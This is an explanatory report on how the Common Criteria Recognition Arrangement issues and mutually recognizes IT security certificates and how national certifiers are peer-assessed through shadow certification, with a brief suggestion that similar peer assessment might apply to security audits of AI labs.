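# Peer assessment of national certification schemes under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

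## How a Common Criteria certificate is issued and what recognition means

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is an agreement among governments to accept one another's security certificates for IT products. It had 36 member countries in August 2025. A company that makes a firewall, a database or a smart-card chip can have it evaluated once, in one member country, and the other members will, within limits, accept the resulting certificate without testing the product again. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for stating what security a product offers and evaluating whether it delivers it. According to the current list on the Common Criteria portal, the arrangement's website, 18 members issue certificates that all the others recognize, and 18 only accept them.

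A state that accepts a foreign certificate has usually seen neither the product's design nor the laboratory's test results. To give each other grounds for trust, the arrangement's members assess one another's national certifiers. Experts from a few countries examine how another country's certifier works, once before the members admit it and then about every five years. The same method might let states rely on one another's security audits of AI labs, which are independent examinations of how well an AI developer protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and systems from theft and tampering. Whether it could depends a good deal on what Common Criteria certificates are and how much a state promises when it recognizes one.

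### From security target to certificate

The American company Fortinet sells firewalls that run an operating system named FortiOS. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), the arrangement's public list, includes FortiOS version 7.0.7, which the Dutch scheme certified in August 2023. A scheme consists of a country's certifier, the laboratories it licenses and the rules they all follow. Fortinet did not have to use its home country's scheme, and other versions of FortiOS on the list have Canadian certificates.

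To get a firewall onto that list, the developer first writes a security target. This document identifies the product and version, describes its security functions, such as filtering traffic by rule or logging what administrators do, and specifies the depth of the evaluation. In all but the simplest evaluations, the developer must also derive those functions from the threats the product faces, the policies of the organizations that will use it, and assumptions about its surroundings, such as that it sits in a locked server room. The target sets the scope of the evaluation, so nobody evaluates a function the developer leaves out, and a buyer who reads only the certificate may not notice the omission.

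Next the developer, or another sponsor, hires an evaluation laboratory, usually a commercial company. The laboratory works under contract to its client but is independent of the developer. Its evaluators follow the Common Methodology, a companion manual to the standard. They read design documents and user guidance, look at how the developer controls changes and delivers the product, run tests, and search for vulnerabilities. They then send the certifier their findings in an evaluation technical report.

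The certifier is the national body that oversees evaluations and issues certificates. Its staff monitor evaluations in progress and review the technical report, without repeating the laboratory's work. They decide whether the evaluators applied the criteria and methods correctly and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. If so, the certifier issues the certificate along with a certification report, a public summary of the results. The glossary to the arrangement's earlier text, Common Criteria (2000), describes the certification report as confirming these same points, which means the report is a judgment about the laboratory's evaluation and only indirectly about the firewall.

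The member government then authorizes the certificate, which allows it to carry the arrangement's mark, and the other members recognize it. A listing normally lasts five years. The one for FortiOS 7.0.7, for example, runs until 14 August 2028 and will then move to an archive unless the certificate's validity is formally extended.

### Accreditation and licensing

Before a laboratory may evaluate products, it ordinarily has to satisfy two bodies. One is a national accreditation body, which confirms that the laboratory meets a general standard of impartiality and of technical and procedural competence. That standard, now ISO/IEC 17025, also covers laboratories that test drinking water or concrete. An accreditor can establish that a laboratory calibrates its equipment, keeps proper records and has no stake in the result, but whether its staff would find a flaw in a firewall is a more specialized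 question.

The certifier licenses the laboratory. The Common Criteria text of 2000 defines a licensed laboratory as one that the certifier has assessed as technically competent in IT security evaluation and formally authorized to work within the scheme. The certifier publishes a licensing policy with its training and security requirements for applicants. After licensing a laboratory, it has a continuing duty to ensure that the laboratory evaluates impartially, applies the criteria consistently and protects confidential material.

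Not every laboratory or certifier had to be accredited, however. Under the 2000 text, a laboratory could instead be established under a country's laws or official administrative procedures, provided it met the arrangement's own requirements. Certifiers could likewise obtain accreditation, for which the standard is now ISO/IEC 17065, or rely on a legal basis in their own country. A foreign government therefore could not assume that an accreditor had examined a given certifier, and some other kind of check was needed.

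### Assurance levels and collaborative profiles

How thoroughly the laboratory examines a product depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL). There are seven levels, and each requires more evidence or deeper analysis than the one below. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines them as packages of numbered components. Three groups of components show roughly how the requirements increase, with a higher number meaning a more demanding component.

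| Level | Official name | Design description | Source code or equivalent | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | none | none | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 1 | none | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | none | 2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | 4 | 1 | 4 |
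| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 6 | 2 | 5 |

EAL1 is meant for products whose users do not regard the threats as serious. A laboratory can carry it out cheaply and without the developer's help, by testing the product as sold, reading its manuals and searching public sources for known weaknesses. At EAL2 the developer must provide some description of the design. EAL3 requires more design detail and adds checks on the security of the development site, but the vulnerability analysis is the same as at EAL2. EAL4 is a larger step, because evaluators also examine source code or its hardware equivalent. Firewalls are often certified at EAL4. Smart-card chips are certified at higher levels, and Samsung has several on the list at EAL5 and EAL6.

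A plus sign, as in the "EAL4+" of FortiOS 7.0.7, means that the developer has added a component to the level or replaced one with a stronger version. The most common addition is flaw remediation, which covers how the developer receives reports of security flaws and gets corrections to users. None of the seven levels includes it, so a developer who wants credit for it must add it. The standard does not allow components to be removed from a level.

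An assurance level indicates how rigorously a product was evaluated, not how good the product is. A firewall with a short, modest security target can reach EAL4 while a better one with a long target is certified at EAL2. Two certificates at the same level are also hard to compare because each developer chose what to claim.

The arrangement addresses this with collaborative protection profiles. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product, and a collaborative one is written by an international technical community of vendors, laboratories and governments. When the arrangement's members announced the approach in 2014, about ten countries and ten to twenty vendors were taking part in each community, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The first profiles, published in February 2015, covered network devices, firewalls and full drive encryption.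 Each profile comes with a supporting document that tells evaluators which tests to perform for each requirement. Some of these documents are only guidance, but others are mandatory, and according to Common Criteria's *Publications*, a certificate qualifies for mutual recognition only if the laboratory applied them.

A firewall developer who has a product evaluated against a protection profile therefore gives up most of the freedom to choose what to claim. The 2022 version of the standard tightened this by adding exact conformance, which also bars an evaluation from going beyond the profile's scope. Buyers can compare the resulting certificates. A developer with an unusual product for which no community has written a profile does not benefit and has to fall back on the assurance levels.

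### What members recognize now

Members currently recognize certificates for products that comply with a collaborative profile, which may use assurance components up to EAL4 plus flaw remediation. Without a collaborative profile, they recognize certificates at EAL1 and EAL2, also with flaw remediation.

A certificate above EAL2 remains valid in the country that issued it, but other members recognise it only as EAL2. BSI, the German certifier, states the rule in terms of components in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*: a component above the limit counts only up to the limit. Japan and Canada therefore treat the Dutch EAL4+ certificate for FortiOS 7.0.7 as EAL2, unless the product also claims a collaborative profile. The Dutch company Fox-IT holds a Dutch EAL7+ certificate for its data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only, and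 under the same rule other members treat that certificate as EAL2.

Some developers seem to respond by certifying a product more than once. Waterfall Security Solutions, another maker of one-way gateways, obtained a Dutch certificate for version 2 of its WF-500 in March 2023. Less than eight weeks later, it obtained a Singaporean certificate for what looks like the same product, at the same level and with the same additions. The Common Criteria list does not include reasons for either certification. But the level was EAL4+, and Singapore had no commitment under the arrangement to credit the Dutch result beyond EAL2. If that was the reason, the duplication that the arrangement is meant to prevent still occurs above EAL2.

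That ceiling used to be higher. A few states made the first version of the arrangement in the late 1990s. The members' 2014 press release dates its ratification to 1999, while other histories date the signing to 1998. European governments also concluded a separate recognition agreement in that period, SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999), which is easy to mistake for it. The second text of the worldwide arrangement took effect on 23 May 2000, with agencies from 13 countries, and covered EAL1 to EAL4. The current text, which 26 governments ratified on 8 September 2014, cut general recognition to EAL2 in favor of the collaborative profiles. A transition for updates to older certificates ran until 8 September 2017. Membership has grown since, with Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joining in the summer of 2025, and ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*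 lists another round of signings for 29 September 2026.

The standard is revised on its own schedule. In April 2026, Japan's certifier named the 2022 version as current in JISEC's *CC/CEM*, a month before ISO (2026) published a new edition.

### What recognition commits a state to

As the arrangement's glossary defines recognition, a member that recognizes a certificate acknowledges that the evaluation and certification in another member's country were done professionally and met the arrangement's conditions. It also intends to give the certificate equal weight.

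"Professional" has a technical meaning here. Under Article 5 of the Common Criteria text of 2000, the evaluators must have used the accepted criteria and methods, within a scheme run by a certifier that the members have approved. At a minimum, the laboratory must be accredited and licensed, or have equivalent standing under national law, and the other members must have approved the certifier. A government can establish these facts about institutions and procedure without knowing anything about the firewall, so recognition takes little enough work to extend to thousands of products.

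Recognition is therefore much less than a recommendation. Article 18 states that a certificate is not an endorsement, warranty or guarantee of the product by the certifier or by the state that authorized the certifier. Recognition by another state does not add one. If attackers break into a ministry through a certified firewall, the ministry has no claim under the arrangement against the country that certified the firewall.

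Recognition does not oblige anyone to buy a certified product. The Common Criteria portal describes the aim as a situation in which certified products "can be procured or used without the need for further evaluation". This removes the lack of a domestic evaluation as a reason to refuse a foreign product, but buyers can still refuse it because of its price, its performance or distrust of the vendor. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the value of certificates in modest terms. When it stopped issuing them in 2019, it undertook to keep recognizing those of other members as giving "a level of confidence" in the products.

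Article 3 lets a member decline even this limited recognition in two situations: when it would conflict with national, international or European law, and when the product is used to protect classified information or information with a similar official marking. The second exception covers only that application, so a defense ministry may refuse the Dutch certificate for its secret network but must still recognize it for its office network. In practice, though, it excludes from recognition the uses where a mistaken certificate would do most harm. States that want to rely on each other's certificates for those uses can make separate bilateral or multilateral agreements, and according to the preamble of the 2000 text, they are expected to do so for some sensitive government systems.

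Even outside these exceptions, the commitment is political. Under Article 18, the arrangement has no binding effect in national, international or European law, and the members agree not to try to enforce it in any court. The wording is accordingly weak. Members "plan to" recognize certificates, and each "should" recognize those that qualify. If two members disagree over a certificate, they negotiate, then take the matter to the Management Committee, on which every member sits. If that also fails, a member may stop recognizing the certificates in question and notify the committee. Because no court will enforce recognition, the arrangement can work only as long as each government believes that the others' certifiers are competent.

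### Product, laboratory, certifier

A recognized certificate depends on three separate checks that are easily confused. Evaluators check whether the product, such as a firewall, does what its security target claims, and the certifier reviews their findings. An accreditation body and the certifier check whether the laboratory's staff are impartial and able to do this work. The third check is of the certifier itself, and covers whether it licenses only capable laboratories, catches weak technical reports, and withholds certificates when it should.

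Experts from other member states examine this last question in a peer assessment. They may follow a real evaluation or review the files of finished ones, but they judge only how the certifier handled them. A Japanese agency that installs a firewall because it has a Dutch certificate is relying on a Dutch-licensed laboratory's work and a Dutch certifier's review of it. Japanese experts have, at most, taken part in a peer assessment of the certifier.

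## Members that issue certificates and members that only accept them

Japan can send experts to assess the Dutch certifier because Japan has its own certifier, whose staff do the same job. Finland accepts Dutch certificates but issues none, so it has no such staff to send and has to rely on reports by experts from Japan or another issuing country. Half of the arrangement's members now accept certificates without issuing any.

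### Authorizing members, consuming members and qualified participants

The members are government bodies. Under Article 1 of the 2000 Common Criteria arrangement, an authorizing member sponsors a certifier in its own country and authorizes that certifier's certificates. A consuming member recognizes certificates without issuing any. It must have an interest in using certified products, but it doesn't need a laboratory, a certifier or any other means of evaluating them.

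An issuing member's certifier has to give the other members its rules, its quality manual, its licensing policy and the addresses of its laboratories, and send updates when any of these change. Its government sends them a copy of every certificate and certification report, and should also list the products that other members have certified. Consuming members have to provide much less. Like all members, they have to explain how their national laws affect recognition and warn the others of changes that might interfere with it.

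An authorizing member that can also supply assessors is a "qualified participant". It can be a government body that is itself the certifier, as Germany's BSI is, or one that controls enough of a certifier's resources and expertise to provide technical experts for shadow certifications. A ministry that sponsors a private certifier might not qualify, because it could authorize the company's certificates without having the power to send the company's staff abroad for two weeks. The Common Criteria portal directs schemes that have applied for this status to the shadow certification procedure.

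Under the 2000 text, the Management Committee picks one or more qualified participants to carry out each peer assessment, and qualified participants share the cost of assessing one another's certifiers. A certifier that doesn't belong to a qualified participant pays for its whole periodic assessment, including the assessors' salaries.

*Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020), the CCRA's procedure for assessing new certifiers, requires each team member to have at least two years' experience as a certifier at a scheme and to know how their own country accredits laboratories. Consuming members can rarely offer such a person. They can ask to send observers, who see the same documents as the team and may join in the same activities, but don't have to lead any of the work or write any of the report. If an observer has the required experience, the team leader may promote them to full team member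 after checking that the scheme under assessment doesn't object. The procedure doesn't require the two years to be recent, so Britain, which issued certificates until 2019, may still employ people who could serve.

Each country, whether it issues certificates or only accepts them, has one vote on the Management Committee, which decides by simple majority unless the arrangement requires unanimity. The 2000 text required unanimity to admit a country, accept a certifier, change the text or end the arrangement. A consuming member could therefore block a certifier that every issuing country wanted to accept. The Executive Subcommittee handles day-to-day business, including the technical assessment of new certifiers. Its seats originally went to the qualified participants and a limited number of others, but all members have been able to take part since 2014.

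### The membership and how it has grown

In August 2026 the CCRA portal (the initials are the arrangement's) listed 18 members of each kind.

| Region | Authorizing | Consuming |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea | Bangladesh, Indonesia, New Zealand, Pakistan |
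| Middle East and Africa | Qatar, Turkey | Ethiopia, Israel, Jordan |
| North America | Canada, United States | none |

Any country that signed at the ceremony planned for 29 September 2026 would come on top of these.

The members' agencies vary widely. In an older CCRA list of national contacts, the Spanish certifier has its address at the National Intelligence Center and the American one at the Department of Defense. Turkey's certifier is part of the national standards institute, Poland's is a research institute, and a private company, TrustCB, operates the Dutch scheme. Among the consuming members, Greece's contact is its intelligence service and Austria's is the Federal Chancellery. An assessor may therefore come from an agency with intelligence or defense duties and spend two weeks reading confidential files about another country's commercial products. This is one reason the assessed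 scheme has to arrange non-disclosure agreements before the visit.

Since the current text of the arrangement took effect in 2014, nearly all the net growth has been in consuming members. The announcements on the Common Criteria portal yield these totals:

| Date | Authorizing | Consuming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| January 2019 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| March 2023 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
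| August 2025 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The number of authorizing members has barely changed, although Singapore, Poland and Qatar gained the status and Britain and New Zealand gave it up.

The last five members to join are all consuming members. The portal announced Belgium and Jordan together in December 2024, Ukraine in June 2025, Bangladesh in July and Cyprus in August. Each announcement included the same prediction that the newcomers would greatly benefit the arrangement's "longevity and strength". The new members make certificates more useful, because a firewall with a Dutch certificate is now recognized in five more countries at no further cost to its developer, but they don't add anyone who can assess a certifier.

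Joining the arrangement commits a country to little beyond recognizing certificates. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority, which represents the country in the arrangement, said that Cyprus, as a new member, will recognize certificates for IT products and protection profiles. The authority is also Cyprus's designated national cybersecurity certification authority, but it announced no plan to issue certificates under the arrangement.

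### Why issuing and recognizing are separate

The preamble to the 2000 text briefly argues for the split. A certifier can do trustworthy work whether or not it is part of a government, so the arrangement should have room for both kinds. But recognizing a foreign certificate involves decisions and commitments that only a government can make, such as what its ministries may buy. If the arrangement had treated issuing and recognizing as one function, it would have had to either exclude private certifiers or let companies make promises on behalf of states.

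The split also lets a government join without its own certification body, which has a larger effect on the size of the membership. Otherwise, 18 of the 36 members would have had to set one up or stay out.

It makes sense that the two roles have different entry requirements. A country that wants to accept certificates must uphold the arrangement's principles and get the other members' consent. If it is careless, the harm falls mostly on its own buyers. A country that wants to issue certificates is asking 35 other governments to rely on its judgment, and a weak certifier could put badly evaluated products into offices in all of them. The members therefore examine the certifier first, by shadow certification.

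### Two years as a consuming member

A country must have been a consuming member for at least two years before it can apply to issue certificates. The Management Committee adopted this rule on 18 September 2006, following a proposal from the Executive Subcommittee. According to CCRA's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant* (2006), the subcommittee thought that a country needed the time to gain experience in setting up and running a scheme, and to learn how mutual recognition works. The rule was still among the procedures for prospective issuers on the portal in March 2026.

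The subcommittee wanted a country to wait two years before undergoing shadow certification, but the committee's decision requires two years before the country can apply, which makes the real wait longer. Singapore took about two and a half years from the announcement of its signing to its acceptance as an issuer, Poland just over four and Qatar nearly seven. The two-year minimum is unlikely to explain why Poland and Qatar took so long.

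The two-year rule is a crude test of experience because it counts time spent as a member rather than time spent certifying. A country could meet it without licensing a single laboratory, while one that had certified products competently for a decade outside the arrangement would still have to wait. Only the shadow certification assesses the certifier's competence. The rule does give the other members time to get to know the officials they will later be asked to trust, and it gives the applicant time to send observers to other countries' assessments.

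A country that uses the wait as the subcommittee intended may have trouble attracting developers. An applicant has to offer the shadow team at least two evaluations to choose from, so it needs developers willing to use its scheme before other members recognize its certificates. Developers who want to sell abroad have a reason to go to an established certifier instead.

### What consuming members gain and give up

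A country that imports most of its security products gets most of the arrangement's benefits as a consuming member. Its ministries can buy certified firewalls and smart cards without paying for new evaluations. It receives the other members' certificates and certification reports, and it can help write the collaborative protection profiles that determine what laboratories test. It pays its own costs of taking part but doesn't have to maintain a certifier or submit one to assessment.

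Local companies are worse off in a country that only accepts certificates, because they have to get a recognized certificate from another country's scheme, possibly in a foreign language. When Singapore became an authorizing member in 2019, Computer Weekly's *Singapore can now certify security products based on Common Criteria* reported that local security firms no longer needed to send their products overseas for certification. It also described Singapore's market as dominated by global suppliers, with a growing number of local companies. A government with few or no such companies loses little by letting other members issue the certificates.

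The loss of influence is harder to measure. Formally, consuming members lose none, and with 18 votes on each side, the authorizing members could no longer win a majority vote if all the consuming members opposed them, though the two groups have no obvious reason to vote as blocs. But a consuming member lacks a way to form its own opinion. When a new certifier seeks acceptance, all members of the Management Committee vote on the shadow team's report. If the team missed something, officials who have never reviewed an evaluation technical report are unlikely to notice. Sending an observer helps, but a novice will learn more about certification than about that certifier's faults.

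A consuming member depends on other countries both for certificates and for assurance that the certifiers are sound. An authorizing member, by contrast, can compare another certifier's work with its own. Authorizing members also share an interest in the reputation of the certificates they issue. This may make them strict with a weak certifier or reluctant to embarrass it, and a consuming member has few ways to tell which.

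### Countries that stepped back

Singapore left the arrangement altogether in 2015. According to a June announcement on the portal, the country's Infocomm Development Authority was ending its participation because local conditions prevented it from giving the program the level of resources it considered satisfactory. Representatives of the arrangement's three committees had tried and failed to find another solution with the authority.

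Singapore was probably a consuming member when it left, so it had no recognized certificates to give up. The portal listed 17 authorizing schemes in September 2013 and 18 when Singapore became one in January 2019, with no other change announced in between. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the strain came from ordinary membership or from preparing to issue certificates. Either way, a wealthy state with a competent civil service found that it couldn't do the work properly. It rejoined as a consuming member about a year later.

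Britain, one of the 13 countries that signed the 2000 text, stopped issuing certificates and became a consuming member on 1 October 2019. On its Common Criteria page, the National Cyber Security Centre said that good security depends on how developers build products, how organizations design their systems, whether they know what is happening on those systems and how quickly they respond to threats. It said that evaluating individual products could contribute, but was becoming less relevant to Britain. Few British developers or buyers were asking for certificates, and the agency concluded that a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources.

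That is partly a criticism of product certification itself, from an agency that knew it well. Britain still recognizes other countries' certificates, however, and promised to keep helping with collaborative profiles and the underlying international standards. It decided that certificates were worth accepting but not worth the expense of producing, and any member can reach the same conclusion as long as enough others keep issuing them. If many did, the remaining certifiers would have to assess one another using a smaller pool of assessors who already know each other's work.

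New Zealand, which had run a joint certification authority with Australia for years, gave up its authorizing status with effect from October 2021, although this did not appear on the Common Criteria portal until November 2022. The stated aim was to reflect more accurately how much effort New Zealand was putting into the joint program and the arrangement. Australia kept the certification authority and changed the program's name from "Australasian" to "Australian".

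None of these countries attributed its departure to a failed assessment. The reasons they gave would be weak evidence on their own, because Article 16 lets a member leave, or end its certifier's status, by notifying the others in writing, without giving a reason. A government that expected a bad report could do either and cite its budget. But the explanations fit what is known of each country. Singapore came back and later built a certifier that the other members accepted, Britain had little demand for its certificates, and New Zealand had been sharing a certifier that Australia went on running.

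## Shadow certification: how a new national certifier is admitted

Before Singapore could issue recognized certificates, experts from other member countries had to examine how its certifier supervised real evaluations, and then every member government had to agree to accept the certifier. The arrangement calls the experts' examination shadow certification, because they follow the certifier's work on an evaluation or review it afterwards.

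Annex G of the arrangement provides for shadow certification, and the November 2020 version of the CCRA's procedure sets out the steps. The experts prepare for about four weeks, visit for up to two weeks and write a report. They have to decide only whether the certifier supervises its laboratories well enough to meet the arrangement's requirements, not whether the country's laboratories are good.

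### The application

A consuming member that has completed its required two years applies in writing to the chair of the Management Committee. It agrees to hand over its documents, submit two product evaluations for review and pay all the assessment team's costs. It pays even if it fails, so the countries that send experts have no financial reason to pass it.

The chair acknowledges the application within two weeks and forwards it to the Executive Subcommittee, which considers it at its next meeting. Within two weeks of that meeting, the subcommittee's chair replies and, if the application can go ahead, gives a date for the assessment.

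The applicant submits documents describing its whole scheme, including the certifier's quality manual, the legal basis of its authority, its procedures for certifying products and settling disputes, its policy for licensing laboratories, and its rules for protecting commercial secrets. It also submits templates of the certificates and reports it plans to issue. The applicant must explain how national law affects certification and declare that no existing or imminent law gives its certifier or the products it certifies an unfair advantage. A law that let domestic firewalls skip part of the evaluation would presumably give such an advantage.

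### Choosing the evaluations

The team learns most about the certifier's judgment by reviewing evaluations. The applicant must offer at least two candidate evaluations. For each, it briefly describes the product and states the evaluation's current stage and the collaborative profile or assurance level claimed. If a product doesn't follow a collaborative profile, its security requirements must be broad enough for a meaningful assessment, so an applicant shouldn't be able to qualify with a very simple product that has hardly any security functions.

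CCRA's procedure is inconsistent about how many candidate evaluations the team reviews. The overview calls for at least two, a later passage calls for at least one, and in two other passages the team selects one. Some passages give the choice of evaluations to the team, while another gives it to the Executive Subcommittee. The passage on applications calls for two completed evaluations, but others allow unfinished ones if the laboratory has analyzed most of the evidence and the certifier has done significant work. According to the overview, the countries directly involved should agree on the evaluations, which may be how they settle these questions in practice.

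The number of evaluations matters because a certifier's staff may differ in skill, and a single evaluation shows the team only the work of the one or two people who handled it. The CCRA acknowledges that one evaluation may not cover every certification activity or give a representative sample of certifiers, and it tells the team to ask for information from the other candidate evaluations if necessary. But under every version of the rule, the applicant proposes the candidates. A certifier that has handled ten evaluations can therefore offer its best two, a choice that a new certifier with only two doesn't have.

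Some applicants start evaluations to support their application to issue certificates. CyberSecurity Malaysia, which runs Malaysia's scheme, says the scheme began operating in September 2008 and started its first evaluations, at EAL3 and EAL4, for this reason.

The procedure gives developers some reason to take part in such evaluations, because an early customer of a new scheme may get a certificate that is valid abroad. Besides the two candidates, the applicant may put forward two more evaluations that it completed in the 12 months before the assessment. If the team has time to review them and finds them satisfactory, the applicant may certify those products with full recognition.

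### The assessors and their preparation

The team consists of at least two experts, and the procedure requires each to have two years' experience as a certifier. The Executive Subcommittee coordinates the team, and the Management Committee approves it. Under the 2000 text, the Management Committee picked the assessing countries instead. The procedure highly recommends, but does not require, that each expert has taken part in an earlier assessment, at least as an observer. A team could therefore consist of two experienced certifiers who have never assessed anyone. If there are more than four team members and observers in total, the applicant must confirm beforehand that it can accommodate them.

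Preparation begins about four weeks before the visit, when the team leader collects the scheme's written policies and, if there are many, divides them among the members. The experts first go through a checklist of the arrangement's requirements for certifiers. If the certifier is already accredited, they may use the accreditation body's results for part of the checklist.

The team then examines how the certifier manages its staff and laboratories. It checks how the certifier trains individual certifiers, assigns them to evaluations, and makes sure they have enough technical knowledge. It also reviews the certifier's rules on conflicts of interest, its staff's part in assessing laboratories, and how it keeps decisions consistent. If the certifier tells one laboratory that a test satisfies a requirement, it should give a second laboratory with the same question the same answer, so the team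 checks how the certifier records technical decisions and whom it informs.

The leader sends the applicant an agenda at least a week before the visit. The procedure recommends that the leader stay in close contact with the applicant throughout, so the applicant should also know by then which subjects the team wants to pursue.

### What the team reads on site

During the visit, the experts check whether the certifier follows its own written procedures. They interview the staff who handled the evaluations under review, and they should sit in on any meetings those staff have with the laboratory's evaluators during the two weeks. Most of the evidence is in the files. The team must have access to every evaluation document the certifier used, and the procedure lists the documents that most schemes keep.

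| Document | What the assessors want to know |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' work plan | Did the certifier make sure that the evaluation had a clear scope that fitted the standard? |
| Security target | Is it clear which product the laboratory evaluated and what the developer claims for it? |
| Evaluation technical reports | Do they contain enough evidence that the product met the claimed assurance requirements? |
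| Evaluators' observation reports | Did the certifier make sure that someone properly resolved the problems the evaluators raised? |
| Certifier's review comments | Did the certifier notice weaknesses in the laboratory's analysis? |
| Minutes of evaluation team meetings | Did the participants settle the technical issues satisfactorily? |
| Certifier's internal technical records | Did the certifier deal with every issue that affected assurance? |

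The first four documents come from the laboratory or the developer. The experts read them together with the certifier's comments to see how the certifier judged them. For example, they compare the work plan with the effort the laboratory spent, if those figures are available. If a laboratory planned 30 days of vulnerability analysis for a firewall and spent four, there might be a good explanation, but the experts would expect the certifier to have asked for it.

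The assessors also ask how the certifier resolved contentious issues. If the file records no disagreements, the product may have been easy to evaluate, or the certifier may have accepted whatever the laboratory sent. Interviewing the certifier is probably the best way to find out which, since someone who understood the evaluation should be able to explain why they were satisfied.

If an evaluation is still in progress, some of these documents won't exist yet, so the team asks for the equivalent documents from another product's evaluation. This helps fill the gaps, but the experts no longer see one product's evaluation from beginning to end.

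### Why the team does not repeat the laboratory's work

Under the procedure, the experts are not to review the laboratory's work independently, on the grounds that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers it. They may still ask whether the laboratory's reports are good enough to show the certifier that the evaluators followed the right method.

To test a firewall, the evaluators might send malformed packets to see whether any get past the filter. The shadow team checks that the evaluators' report describes the test in enough detail and that the certifier read it critically, but doesn't repeat the test itself. If the evaluators chose the wrong packets but documented the test well, the shadow team will probably learn of the mistake only if the certifier caught it.

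This limit is practical because evaluations take far longer than two weeks, and two experts who tried to repeat even part of one would have little time left to assess the certifier. They might also get into disputes with the laboratory about the firewall. But the limit means that the assessment relies heavily on accreditation, which checks general competence, and on the certifier's own licensing of laboratories. For licensing, the team needs only a description of how the certifier establishes that its laboratories are technically competent.

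Some certifiers check laboratories more directly than the shadow team does. India's certifier belongs to the Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification Directorate (STQC), part of the country's electronics and IT ministry. According to STQC's *CC Scheme Organization, Management and Operations* (2021), the certifier's staff independently perform part of the evaluation work and compare their results with the laboratory's. A shadow team that followed an Indian evaluation could see whether the two sets of results agreed and how the certifier handled any differences, which it could not do with a certifier that only reads reports.

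### Language and secrecy

The applicant must supply its scheme documents in English, and everyone speaks English during the visit unless both sides agree on another language. For the remaining evaluation evidence, English is only "strongly recommended". This leniency is odd, because an expert who can't read the laboratory's technical report can't judge how well the certifier reviewed it. India avoids the problem by requiring English for all documents in its scheme.

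Evaluation files contain developers' trade secrets, including design details and weaknesses the laboratory found. The applicant therefore arranges non-disclosure agreements with the team before the visit. It must also provide a private room where the experts can read, interview staff and write their report, and a way to make copies for use during the visit.

If an applicant has internal documents that it can't show to foreigners, it must find another way to provide the information the experts need, such as a redacted copy. The applicant decides what to redact, and the experts have no obvious way to check that it redacted only what it had to.

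Access to buildings can cause a similar difficulty, especially where the certifier shares premises with an intelligence or defense agency. Security rules may allow some of the visitors into the certifier's offices and keep others out. Under the procedure, team members and observers should work together as far as possible, so a host that can't admit one of them will usually have to bring files and staff out to a room that all of them can enter.

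Laboratories can also refuse to let the team visit. The certifier then tries to hold its meeting with the evaluators at its own premises, so that the experts can still observe. A team can therefore complete a shadow certification without visiting any of the laboratories whose work the new certificates will depend on.

### Verdict, corrections and ballot

Before they leave, the experts go through their list of non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement) with the applicant. The two sides try to agree on the facts and on how the applicant will fix the problems. If they can't agree, the report records the disagreement. If the experts disagree among themselves, it gives both the majority and minority opinions. The experts still report any problems the applicant fixes during the visit, but take the fixes into account in their verdict.

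The team can reach three verdicts. A compliant scheme meets all the arrangement's requirements. A conditionally compliant scheme has to correct the non-conformities the team found. A non-compliant scheme hasn't met the requirements and hasn't shown that it can certify evaluations.

The team leader delivers the report to the Executive Subcommittee within a month of the visit, and the subcommittee's chair informs the applicant of the findings. An applicant with corrections to make has 30 days to propose them and six months to carry them out, while the team leader monitors its progress. When the applicant has finished, the team describes the corrections in the report. Once the subcommittee agrees that they are sufficient, the report goes to the Management Committee.

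All members then have 75 days to vote, and the decision to admit the certifier must be unanimous. The procedure doesn't specify what happens if a member doesn't reply, if an applicant misses the six-month deadline, or after a non-compliant verdict.

By the time the full committee votes, the experts and the subcommittee have both said they are satisfied. A government that votes no has to contradict them, probably without having seen the files. Any of the 36 members can vote no, but an applicant with serious problems is more likely to stall earlier, out of public view. That may be why the Common Criteria portal's news page, which goes back to 2009, lists several acceptances and no rejections.

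### How long admission takes

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the assessment and ballot take just under eleven months.

| Step | Time allowed | Days elapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 weeks | 28 |
| Site visit | 2 weeks | 42 |
| Delivery of the report | 1 month | 72 |
| Corrections | 6 months | 255 |
| Ballot | 75 days | 330 |

This calculation includes the 30 days for proposing corrections in the six months, as the procedure's overview suggests. If the six months begin only after those 30 days, the total is nearly a year. An applicant that needs no corrections could finish in under five months.

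These figures exclude time spent waiting for meetings. The subcommittee considers an application at its next meeting, and it also discusses the shadow team's report at a meeting. According to the portal, it planned to meet in April and November 2020 but canceled the April meeting because of the pandemic. On the planned schedule, an application that arrived just after one meeting could wait about half a year for the next. The wait for the report discussion matters less, because the applicant can work on its corrections in the meantime.

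The portal's announcements give the dates on which three recent applicants joined as consuming members and became authorizing members.

| Country | Joined as consuming member | Accepted as authorizing member | Time beyond the two-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 29 June 2016 | 12 January 2019 | 6 months |
| Poland | 6 December 2018 | 10 February 2023 | 2 years 2 months |
| Qatar | 29 June 2016 | 9 March 2023 | 4 years 8 months |

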